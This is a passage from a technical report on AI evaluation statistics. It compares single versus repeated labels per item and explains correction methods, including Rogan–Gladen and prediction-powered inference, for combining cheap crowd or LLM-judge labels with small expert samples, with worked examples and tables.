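Money spent on extra labels for an item could instead pay for labels on new items. Dorner and Hardt studied how best to divide a fixed number of labels among items when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, which are models that choose between two options. They proved that, when the number of labels is large enough, collecting one per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

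With labels of accuracy c, the measured gap between two models is 2c − 1 times the true one, as before. Taking a majority of three labels raises the accuracy and so restores part of the gap, which grows by a factor of

1 + 2c(1 − c).

A majority vote among three raters widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.5, and comes near that only when the labels are close to random. Using the same labels on three times as many items leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Labeling more items therefore always helps more than the vote does.

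In the earlier two-option example, where labels were right 80 percent of the time, Model A's expected lead over Model B reached two standard errors at about 285 items. The table adds the figures for majority votes.

| Labels per item | Accuracy of the vote | Measured gap | Items needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6.0 points | 285 | 285 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.9 points | 162 | 486 |
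| 5 | 94% | 8.8 points | 129 | 645 |

Collecting two labels and asking for a third only when they differ would bring the second row down to about 375 labels, still more than 285. Dorner and Hardt note that such adaptive schemes could make repeated labels more competitive, but are harder to analyse.

Comparing 1.73 with 1.5 does not prove the rule, because the comparison is between upper limits on the chance of picking the wrong model, and one limit might be looser than the other. The proof covers only large budgets and uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which that chance falls as a test grows. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception, so they conjecture that the rule holds for budgets of every size.

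### When repeated labels are worth the money

The theorem assumes that new items are free. In the table, three labels per item become the cheaper choice once producing an item costs more than about 1.6 times as much as labelling it. Frontier benchmarks can easily exceed that ratio, since a specialist may spend hours writing one problem.

It also applies only to ranking two models. An evaluator who wants A's actual score has a reason to pay for more votes, because A scores 74 percent with single labels and 85 percent with five votes per item, which is closer to the true 90.

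One assumption about the items on which the models differ is that labels are at least as accurate where only the better model is right as where only the worse one is. The earlier example violated this assumption. Labels were 60 percent accurate where only A, the better model, was right and 90 percent accurate where only B was, so B came out 1 point ahead. Labeling more items would not change that order, but taking the majority of five votes per item raises the two accuracies to 68 and 99 percent, which puts A ahead by about half a point.

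The other assumption is about how much items vary in difficulty. Voting helps less when raters find some items easy and others nearly impossible, which normally strengthens the case for single labels. But if the variation is mostly among items that only the worse model gets right, it weakens the labels that favour that model, and voting may then be the better choice.

Finally, raters must be right more than half the time on every item. This is true by definition when the crowd's majority decides what is correct, but it can fail on questions of fact. Suppose raters are right only 40 percent of the time on items that only A gets right, because A knows more than they do. A then appears 7 points behind with single labels and 10 points behind with five votes per item. Neither way of spending the budget helps, because most raters are wrong on those items.

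Dorner and Hardt leave open whether it is worth asking several raters per item when there are more than two options. They suggest that the most popular label might carry enough information to justify it.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

Korn and Welty (2026), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This seems to contradict Dorner and Hardt, but the advice is based mainly on measures other than accuracy. The study behind it, *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), agrees with Dorner and Hardt about accuracy on two-option tasks.

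Pandita and colleagues simulated evaluations using datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. Each simulated item has its own probability for each label a rater might give it. Model A draws its answers from the same probabilities as the raters, so it imitates them perfectly, while Model B draws from a version with added noise. The researchers varied the number of items and raters to find the cheapest test that could reliably distinguish the two models.

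They compared the models with the raters in several ways. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common label. Total variation adds up, for each item, the differences between the share of raters and the share of the model's answers in each category, then averages these sums over items. If six in ten raters call one comment toxic and nine in ten say so of another, only total variation reflects that difference.

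| Dataset | Labels needed, accuracy | Best number of raters per item | Labels needed, total variation | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

One rater per item cannot show how opinion divides. If 60 percent of people find a comment toxic, a single label puts the share at either 0 or 100 percent, while 100 labels usually come within 10 points of it. But collecting that many labels per item is wasteful when the goal is to compare models' accuracy. In simulations with 2,500 labels on toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86 percent of the time when each item had one label, but only 23 percent of the time when ten items had 250 labels each. Many of the other ten-item runs were probably ties, since two models can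 easily get the same number right out of ten.

The best number of raters per item also depends on the number of label options. On job-related tweets with twelve possible labels, accuracy as a metric worked best with 100 raters per item. In simulations with uneven categories, the best number was 4 for four options, 10 for five and 80 for twelve. This fits Dorner and Hardt's suspicion that their rule may not extend beyond two options. However, part of the gain may arise because the simulated models also gave many answers per item and took the most common one.

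Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new labels to confirm their results, and they tried only one kind of noise. In their simulations, the best possible model is the one that reproduces human opinion exactly. That is a reasonable goal for judging offence, but a model that matched the spread of raters' opinions on whether a proof is correct would reproduce their mistakes along with their correct verdicts.

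### The number of different raters

Both studies treat every label as an independent draw from a large crowd, but a real rater labels many items. A harsh rater who labels twenty comments shifts all twenty labels in the same direction. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled the toxicity labels in their original batches of twenty. This raised the number of labels needed to compare models on accuracy from 500 to 2,500, but one label per item remained the best choice.

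Even with one label per item, the evaluator should therefore divide the items among several raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studied a panel of nine LLM judges, found that below a certain number of judges no number of items could reach the desired precision. This is probably because each judge favours particular models, and adding items does not average that out. Dividing the labels among too many judges is a problem, though, if the evaluator also wants to estimate how reliable each judge is. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding judges made the ranking worse when there were few comparisons to divide among them and better when there were many.

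Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per item for a small sample before the main round. Disagreement in that sample can expose ambiguous questions and unclear instructions while there is time to fix them, or show that some items need raters with particular expertise. It will not expose items to which all the raters give the same wrong label. To find those, the evaluator needs correct labels from another source, such as an expert, for at least some of the sample.

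## Correcting cheap labels with a small expert sample

Experts can rarely label every answer, but an evaluator can use a few hundred expert labels to estimate how a crowd errs and then correct the crowd's score for the rest. Suppose that 5,000 of Model A's answers have one crowd label each, and another 200, drawn at random from the same test, have both a crowd label and an expert label. Suppose also that Model A's true score is 90 percent and that the sample matches the test exactly, so 180 of the 200 answers are right and 20 are wrong. The crowd passes 153 of the right answers (p = 0.85) and rejects 8 of the wrong ones (q = 0.40). It therefore passes 165 of the 200 answers, which gives Model A a score of 82.5 percent instead of 90.

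Every method in this section treats the expert's verdict as the truth. If the experts judged only 95 percent of right answers and 95 percent of wrong ones correctly, they would pass 86 percent of Model A's answers, and even a perfect correction would put the model's accuracy at 86 percent instead of the true 90 percent.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. If doctors know how often the test misses sick people and how often it flags healthy ones, they can work back from the share of positive results to the share of people who are ill. The same algebra applies to labels. The measured score, m, equals (p + q − 1)b + (1 − q), and solving for the true score gives

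b = (m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

The evaluator takes m from the 5,000 crowd labels and p and q from the shared sample. For Model A, the result is (0.825 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.90.

Dividing by 0.25 magnifies the effect of every error in the inputs. With 5,000 labels, m has a standard error of √(0.825 × 0.175 / 5,000), or 0.54 points. The division multiplies this by four, so b would have a standard error of 2.1 points even if the evaluator knew p and q exactly. The estimate of p comes from 180 right answers and has a standard error of 2.7 points. An error in p changes b by b / (p + q − 1), or 3.6 times as much, so it contributes 9.6 points. The estimate of q comes from only 20 wrong answers and has a standard error of 11 points, but it matters less because Model A gives few wrong answers. An error in q is multiplied by (1 − b) / (p + q − 1), or 0.4, so it contributes 4.4 points. These errors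 are independent, so their squares add, and the corrected score has a standard error of 10.8 points. Using the 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats an average of the same number of expert labels, assuming unlimited cheap ones. If raters are equally accurate on right and wrong answers, they must judge at least 85 percent of each correctly for a model that is right half the time, and about 93 percent for a model that is right 90 percent of the time. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

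The correction gives a realistic margin of error. In simulations with 1,000 cheap labels, 200 expert labels and a judge with p = 0.90 and q = 0.70, Lee and colleagues' 95 percent intervals contained the true score about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except for models with true scores at which the bias is close to zero.

The correction quickly becomes unreliable when experts have seen few answers of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's estimates of how often language models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. On one catalogue of films, the experts' sample had only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that passed everything in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. In that case m is 100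 percent, and the formula gives a true score of at least 100 percent whatever p and q are, so it cannot recover any of the defects.

### Borrowed error rates

Evaluators can save expert labels by estimating p and q once and reusing them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this causes no bias if raters' error rates on right answers and on wrong answers don't depend on which model wrote them, even when the share of right answers differs between models.

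Model A's and Model B's raters violate that assumption because B's writing sways them. Applying A's error rates to B's measured score of 88 percent gives (0.88 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.25, or 112 percent. Applying B's rates (p = 0.90, q = 0.20) to A's measured score gives 25 percent. An evaluator would notice that 112 percent is impossible, but could mistake 25 percent for a real result.

Impossible scores also occur in practice. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full test and used them to correct accuracy on easier subsets. Thirty of the 35 corrected figures exceeded 100 percent, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100 percent. More labels would not have helped, because the judges were more accurate on the easier items than on the full test.

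A mismatch is harder to notice when the corrected figures look reasonable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. They then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including some that did. They call this transfer plausible but untested. They could test it by having people label a few dozen pairs of comments from two human reviewers.

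### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It corrects the average error of the cheap labels directly, without estimating p or q. For Model A, it works as follows:

1. Average the 5,000 crowd labels, which gives 82.5 percent.
2. For each answer in the shared sample, subtract the crowd's label from the expert's. The difference is 1 for the 27 right answers that the crowd failed, −1 for the 12 wrong answers that it passed and 0 for the other 161. The average is 15/200, or 7.5 points.
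3. Add the two figures, which gives 90 percent.

The crowd average has a standard error of 0.54 points, as before. The differences have a variance of 39/200 − 0.075², or 0.189, so their average has a standard error of √(0.189/200), or 3.08 points. The combined standard error is 3.12 points, which is worse than the 2.12 points from the expert labels alone. The correction varies more from sample to sample than the score from expert labels alone because the crowd disagrees with the experts on 19.5 percent of answers, while the model is wrong on only 10 percent.

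A later version of the method, often called PPI++, gives the crowd less influence. It starts from the experts' average and adjusts it:

estimate = expert average + λ × (crowd average on the 5,000 − crowd average on the shared sample).

If λ is 0, the crowd labels have no effect on the estimate, and if λ is 1, the method is plain PPI. Both crowd averages estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even when the cheap labels are biased.

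Suppose the experts pass 90 percent of the shared sample, and the crowd happens to pass 86 percent of it but only 82.5 percent of the other 5,000 answers. That gap might mean the shared sample was unusually easy, so plain PPI subtracts the full 3.5 points from the experts' pass rate, which gives an estimate of 86.5 percent. A smaller adjustment is better here because most of the variation in this crowd's verdicts is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

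The best λ depends on how well the crowd's verdict predicts whether an answer is right. Of the answers the crowd passes, 92.7 percent are right (765 of every 825), compared with 77.1 percent of those it fails (135 of every 175), a difference of 0.156. The formula multiplies this difference by 5,000/5,200 because the crowd's average on the 5,000 answers is also slightly uncertain, which gives a λ of 0.15. With this λ, the estimate in the example above would fall by only half a point, to 89.5.

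With this weight, the variance of the experts' average shrinks by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between crowd and expert labels, again multiplied by 5,000/5,200. The squared correlation is only 0.039 for Model A, so the 5,000 crowd labels reduce the standard error only from 2.12 points to 2.12 × √(1 − 0.0375), or 2.08.

The correction helps more when the rater is more accurate. The table also includes this report's first example, which has a true score of 80 percent, p = 0.90 and q = 0.70. Both columns assume 5,000 crowd labels and 200 items labeled by both the crowd and experts.

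| Method | Standard error, Model A | Standard error, first example |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels alone | 0.5 points (bias −7.5) | 0.6 points (bias −2) |
| Expert labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Plain PPI | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |

In the first example, the raw crowd score is typically closer to the truth than any corrected score, because its bias is only two points. Greiner found in 2003 that the Rogan–Gladen correction can also increase the average squared error in this way. But an evaluator needs expert labels to learn that the bias is small enough to justify using the raw score.

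### Comparing the two corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the corrections in the table holds generally. If raters are imperfect but better than chance, plain PPI has a smaller large-sample error than Rogan–Gladen when both use the same sample. With pass-or-fail labels, PPI with the best weight does as well as any method can without further information or assumptions.

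One test of these methods used Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating the users' choices as the truth. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 supplied the cheap labels, and a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, served as the shared sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 percent intervals from weighted PPI contained the true win rate about as often as they should. They averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals ruled out almost no possible win rates.

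The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula, so the judges' labels seem to have added little or nothing here. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise reports that the gains from weighted PPI are often small or negligible in practice. Very small samples are a further problem because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes formulas for how many labels a study using PPI needs, but in simulations they were noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 expert labels.

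PPI assumes that the shared sample represents the answers under evaluation. Evaluators can guarantee this by drawing the sample at random. If somebody else drew it, evaluators can compare the crowd's pass rate on the sample with its pass rate on the answers under evaluation. For Model A, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5.4 points, so a larger gap suggests that the sample is unrepresentative. A smaller gap is weaker evidence that the sample is representative, because two sets of answers can have the same pass rate but different mistakes.

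The assumption fails when the model changes. Suppose developers improve Model A until it is right 95 percent of the time, while the raters' p and q stay the same. The crowd then marks 83.75 percent of its answers correct. Adding PPI's old correction of 7.5 points gives 91.25 percent, while Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 95 percent. So PPI needs new expert labels for each model, and Rogan–Gladen can do without them only if the raters' error rates stay the same.

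Fiedler compared the methods on the two small models that answered MMLU-Pro questions. The figures below show Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets. In the "shared" row, the error rates for both models come from one model's answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
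| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted PPI, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made both comparisons worse. Weighted PPI identified the right winner in biology but overestimated its lead, and even the lower end of its interval was above the true lead. PPI is unbiased over repeated samples, so an unlucky expert sample could explain this. Fiedler sees the result as a reason not to trust any correction when the judge is very poor.

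Fiedler suggests calculating p + q − 1 separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing error rates between models. On biology it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing. On mathematics it was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance, yet sharing still produced a false winner. Passing this check is not enough to justify sharing, especially when two models are nearly tied. The check also reduces the saving from sharing, because it needs expert labels for every model.

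### Filling in the missing expert labels

PPI uses only the crowd's verdict on answers that have no expert label. An evaluator with more information can estimate the probability that each of these answers is right, use those probabilities in place of the missing expert labels, and calculate the score from the completed set.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes one such method, Maven, which Meta uses to measure its own models. Maven handles tasks with two possible labels, where the model under test gives each item a score. A moderation model, for example, might score posts by how likely they are to break the rules. Maven combines these scores with many crowd labels and some expert labels in a hierarchical Bayesian model. This model starts with a range of plausible values for each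 unknown quantity, such as the crowd's accuracy, and narrows the range using the labels.

The scores are useful because crowd workers' error rates vary from item to item. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, had already built a system at Meta that let both the share of true positives and the accuracy of labellers vary with a classifier's score. Maven uses only the order of the scores, so it can handle both a model that scores nearly everything close to zero and one that spreads its scores evenly.

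Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that Maven's estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone. According to an earlier summary, *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels*, Maven matched the expert-only estimate for one production model, with the same variance and 42 percent lower labelling costs. This result comes from a single model at the company that developed the method, and statistically indistinguishable estimates can still differ by less than the margin of error.

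A method like Maven uses items with expert labels to predict the labels of items without them. Items with and without expert labels must therefore be alike once the method has accounted for the score and the crowd's verdicts. A user can test this by hiding a random part of the expert labels, having the method predict them and comparing its predictions with the experts' labels. It is worth comparing them separately for items that the whole crowd passed, since shared mistakes go unnoticed there.

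Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, combine the scores of several classifiers. Their method finds patterns of scores that separate the true classes and uses a few labelled items to help match each pattern to a class. Across tasks in healthcare, content moderation, chemistry and text classification, it reduced the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled items alone. The method could fail if the scores form groups for some other reason, such as text length, but hidden expert labels would reveal this too.

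Some methods of this kind, including Dawid–Skene, can work without expert labels, but they then depend heavily on the assumption that labels are independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested that assumption by asking seven open models to judge the same answers ten times each. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that treated the verdicts as independent produced 95 percent intervals for 1 − q, the rate at which the judge passed wrong answers. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test, none of the intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels.

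After Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, their intervals contained the human figure 90 percent of the time on the balanced test. Without expert labels, their method must still assume that the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If the opposite is true, the method reverses the two classes, and the cheap labels don't reveal the mistake. An expert-labelled sample removes the need for this assumption.

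### Tests that allow for uncertain error rates

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model is good enough, for example whether it fails less than 15 percent of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge. In the notation of this report, it works as follows:

1. Estimate p and q from the shared sample.
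2. Calculate what failure rate the cheap labels would show if the model were exactly at the limit. With a limit of 15 percent, Model A's raters would fail 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 18.75 percent of answers.
3. Subtract a safety margin that covers chance in the cheap labels and in the estimates of p and q. For a 5 percent risk of approving a model at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 4.7 points here, which leaves a threshold of 14.1 percent.
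4. Approve the model if the observed failure rate is below the threshold.

The crowd fails 17.5 percent of Model A's answers, so the test does not approve the model, although its true failure rate is 10 percent. If the evaluator had known p and q exactly, the margin would have been 0.9 points and the threshold 17.8 percent, so Model A would have passed. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they compared.

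An ordinary test that used only the 200 expert labels would have had a threshold of 10.8 percent, and Model A would have passed. Feng and colleagues' more elaborate test does better only when the judge is good enough, and they derive the exact condition. They acknowledge that PPI usually detects a good model more reliably than their test does. They see their test's advantage as estimating p and q explicitly, so a user can see why a judge is unsuitable and choose another.

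The test assumes that p and q are the same in the shared sample and in the larger set. This assumption matters in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), where the labelled items came from a different set than the items the researchers wanted to measure. With 48 labelled items for each of two experimental conditions, the corrected difference between the conditions could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger labelled sample would narrow that range, but only labels on the items the researchers wanted to measure could show whether the error rates also held for them.

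Other researchers accept a small bias to reduce random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, q and the failure rate together but restricts p and q to ranges that the expert labels make plausible. For Model A's raters, the ranges would be roughly 82 to 88 percent for p and 29 to 53 percent for q. This prevents the method from settling on unlikely error rates when expert labels are scarce. But each range has only a 75 percent chance of containing the true value, and the estimate is biased when a range misses it.

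The restriction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent. A version that estimated separate error rates for answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels. A user can check the ranges by widening them and seeing whether the results change much.

### Sending disputed answers to experts

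An expert's time seems best spent on answers that cheaper raters disagree about. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* describes how evaluators keep wrong labels if they stop too soon on an item, and waste the budget if they call in an expert too readily. In a medical setting, *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* estimates how useful another expert's opinion would be before evaluators request it, and accounts for experts' tendency to agree with one another.

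The simplest rule is to send an answer to an expert whenever the crowd is split and accept the crowd's verdict otherwise. This relies on unanimous verdicts being correct. Suppose five raters mark each of 1,000 answers from Model A and, as in an earlier example, all five catch the same 40 wrong answers and miss the other 60. Each rater also independently marks 15 percent of the 900 right answers as wrong, so the raters split on about 501 of them. The experts would read only these right answers. The 60 missed answers would still count as right, and Model A would score 96 percent instead of 90.

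Evaluators can find such mistakes by also sending experts a random sample of the undisputed answers. In this example, the five raters unanimously pass about 459 answers, 60 of them wrong. An expert who checked 100 of these at random would expect to find 13 wrong. Multiplying 13 by 4.59 gives an estimate of 60 wrong answers, which brings the score back to 90 percent with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the evaluator had ignored the crowd and used all 601 expert labels on a random sample of the 1,000 answers, the standard error would have been only 0.8 points. Escalation is worthwhile when the raters' mistakes are concentrated among the disputed answers, and the random check shows whether they are.

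A more flexible rule gives every answer some chance of going to an expert, with a higher chance for uncertain ones. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxic comments, describes the most efficient version. When expert labels all cost the same and every item counts equally, an item's chance of going to an expert should be proportional to √(g(1 − g)), where g is a model's guess at the probability that the label is positive. An item with g = 0.5 should then be about 3.6 times as likely to go to an expert as one with g = 0.98.

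The evaluator must then weight each expert correction by one over the answer's chance of selection. If an answer had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching an expert, its correction counts twenty times. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the guesses are poor. Poor guesses do make it less precise, because experts seldom see confident mistakes and each one they do see has a large effect on the score. The evaluator must also record every answer's chance of selection, or nobody can correct the score for experts having seen mostly difficult answers.

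*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) also sends experts the items about which a model is least certain, but does so to produce a complete set of labels with a guaranteed limit on the number of errors. The guarantee requires no strong assumptions about the data because it depends only on randomness in the labelling procedure. However, the amount of expert labelling saved depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) lets the evaluator decide, as part of a statistical test, which items to score with an AI and which of those also need a human label.

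## How much expert labelling cheap labels can save

For Model A, 5,000 crowd labels reduced the standard error from 2.12 points to only 2.08. More crowd labels would not help, because the figure would still be 2.08 with an unlimited supply. Dorner and colleagues measure what proxy labels contribute with the sample efficiency factor,

τ = variance with expert labels alone / variance with expert and proxy labels.

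The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a τ of 2 is equivalent to having twice as many expert labels. With unlimited proxy labels and the best weight, prediction-powered inference (PPI) reaches

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's verdicts and the true ones on the tested model's answers. If m is the measured score, then for pass-or-fail verdicts

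ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m)).

For Model A this is 0.09 × 0.25² / (0.825 × 0.175), or 0.039, which gives a τ of 1.04. Adding any number of crowd labels to 200 expert labels therefore gives at most the precision of 208 expert labels, even though the crowd agrees with the truth on 80.5 percent of answers. For Model B, τ is 1.02. The rater in this report's first example, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.70 on a model that is right 80 percent of the time, gives a τ of 1.5.

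A careful rater can save far more expert labelling. If a rater marks Model A's answers with p = 0.97 and q = 0.90, then ρ² is 0.66 and τ is 2.9, so 200 expert labels combined with this rater's labels give as precise an estimate as nearly 590 expert labels alone. This rater agrees with the truth on 96.3 percent of answers, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to judge how useful a rater is, because a rater who passes everything agrees with the truth on 90 percent of Model A's answers and has a τ of 1.

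The average of p and q is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² and |p + q − 1|. For Model A's original raters, these limits put τ between 1.02 and 1.33. In their experiments, the actual value was usually much closer to the lower limit. They also show that ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of p and q if p + q is at least 1. Raters who catch no more than half of a model's wrong answers can therefore at most double the value of the expert labels.

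### Why no better correction exists

Theorem 5 in Dorner and colleagues shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method can get more from the same labels than PPI. The theorem covers every unbiased method that uses n randomly chosen answers with both an expert and a proxy label, and N others with only a proxy label.

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have given how much information the data contain about the unknown quantities, here b, p and q. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound for b and found that it equals the variance of PPI with the best weight.

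The theorem assumes that the evaluator must learn p and q from expert labels on the model under test. Someone who already knew both exactly could recover b without any expert labels by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to unlimited proxy labels. Using p and q from another model would work nearly as well, but only if they also held for the model under test.

### The factor-two limit

If a proxy agrees with the truth on at least half of a model's answers, but no more often than the model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 (Theorem 6). It follows that τ is at most 2, so proxy labels can save at most half of the expert labels (Corollary 7).

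On a test with two options per question, the agreement rate of a proxy that supplies its own answers equals its accuracy. The condition then means that the proxy is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. This is usually the case when someone tests a new frontier model with an older model or less knowledgeable people.

A simplified version of one of Dorner and colleagues' proofs shows where the factor of two comes from:

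1. Sort the answers into those the proxy passed and those it failed. If a share x of a group is right, the variance within that group is x(1 − x). This is at least half of the smaller share, because the larger share is at least one half.
2. Try to guess the truth from the proxy's verdicts. Following the proxy gives the wrong verdict on at least 1 − b of all answers, since its agreement rate is no higher than b. Calling every answer right gives the wrong verdict on exactly 1 − b. Reversing the proxy's verdicts or calling every answer wrong does no better.
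3. The smaller shares in the two groups, weighted by group size, therefore add up to at least 1 − b. By step 1, the variance that remains after seeing the proxy's verdicts is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Without the proxy, the variance is b(1 − b). The proxy leaves at least 1/(2b) of it, so τ is at most 2b, which is never more than 2.

A proxy that never passes a wrong answer can reach this limit. Suppose it agrees with the truth on 90 percent of 1,000 answers from Model A, failing all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the 900 correct ones. The 800 answers it passes are all correct, so expert labels would add no information about them. Of the 200 it fails, half are correct, so its verdict on those is no better than chance. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the proxy, so τ is 1.8.

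Proxies usually fall well short of this. Dorner and colleagues show that τ is at most 1.125 in the earlier case where one classifier's answers serve as the key and better models get lower scores. The proxy labels then correlate negatively with the truth, but PPI can still use them by giving them a negative weight.

Dorner and colleagues also extend the limit to proxies that are better than the tested model. If the proxy makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε between 0 and 1, then τ is at most 2/ε. Saving 90 percent of expert labels requires a τ of 10, so the proxy can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. The proxy's verdicts can therefore be wrong on at most 2 percent of answers if the model is wrong on 10 percent, and on at most 0.4 percent if the model is wrong on 2 percent.

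A rater's labels therefore lose value as models improve, even if the rater's accuracy stays the same. The table shows this for the careful rater with p = 0.97 and q = 0.90. The last column gives the number of expert labels that, combined with unlimited labels from this rater, would match the precision of 200 expert labels alone.

| Model's true score | Agreement rate | τ | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
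| 80% | 95.6% | 3.9 | 51 |
| 90% | 96.3% | 2.9 | 68 |
| 95% | 96.7% | 2.1 | 94 |
| 98% | 96.9% | 1.5 | 134 |
| 99% | 96.9% | 1.3 | 160 |

The agreement rate rises slightly from row to row, while the labels become less useful. The factor-two limit applies once the model's true score reaches about 97 percent, because the model is then right more often than the rater's verdicts are.

### Crowd workers and language models

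The formula for τ contains only b, p and q, so it applies equally to verdicts from people and from programs. Dorner and colleagues also apply the factor-two limit to crowd workers, whose labels are worth little compared with correct ones if their majority vote is less accurate than the tested model.

Crowd labels of the same quality save less expert labelling now than in 2008, because the programs under test have become more accurate. In Snow and colleagues' 2008 study, a vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7 percent of sentence pairs. If the vote's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, these labels have a τ of 2.6 for a program that is right on 60 percent of pairs, but only 1.3 for one that is right on 95 percent.

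In Hartmann's pronoun study, workers without a background in linguistics were right 69 percent of the time, and the best language model was right 94.5 percent of the time. If a worker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and spread evenly over the two wrong options, p is 0.69, q is about 0.85 and τ is 1.07. Using one such worker per comment, or an LLM judge with the same p and q, to test that model alongside the experts would be as useful as having 7 percent more expert labels.

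### Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024

The limit is a best case, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated τ for real judges and models. On MMLU, they used the top ten models on the HELM leaderboard as of July 2024 and some weaker ones. The judge's answers replaced the answer key, as in their ranking experiments. τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, τ stayed below 2, and many values were far below 2.

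The MT-Bench analysis used GPT-4's verdicts on replies from six models from 2023 and treated the majority vote of human experts as the truth. Some values of τ came close to 2, but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, τ was below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

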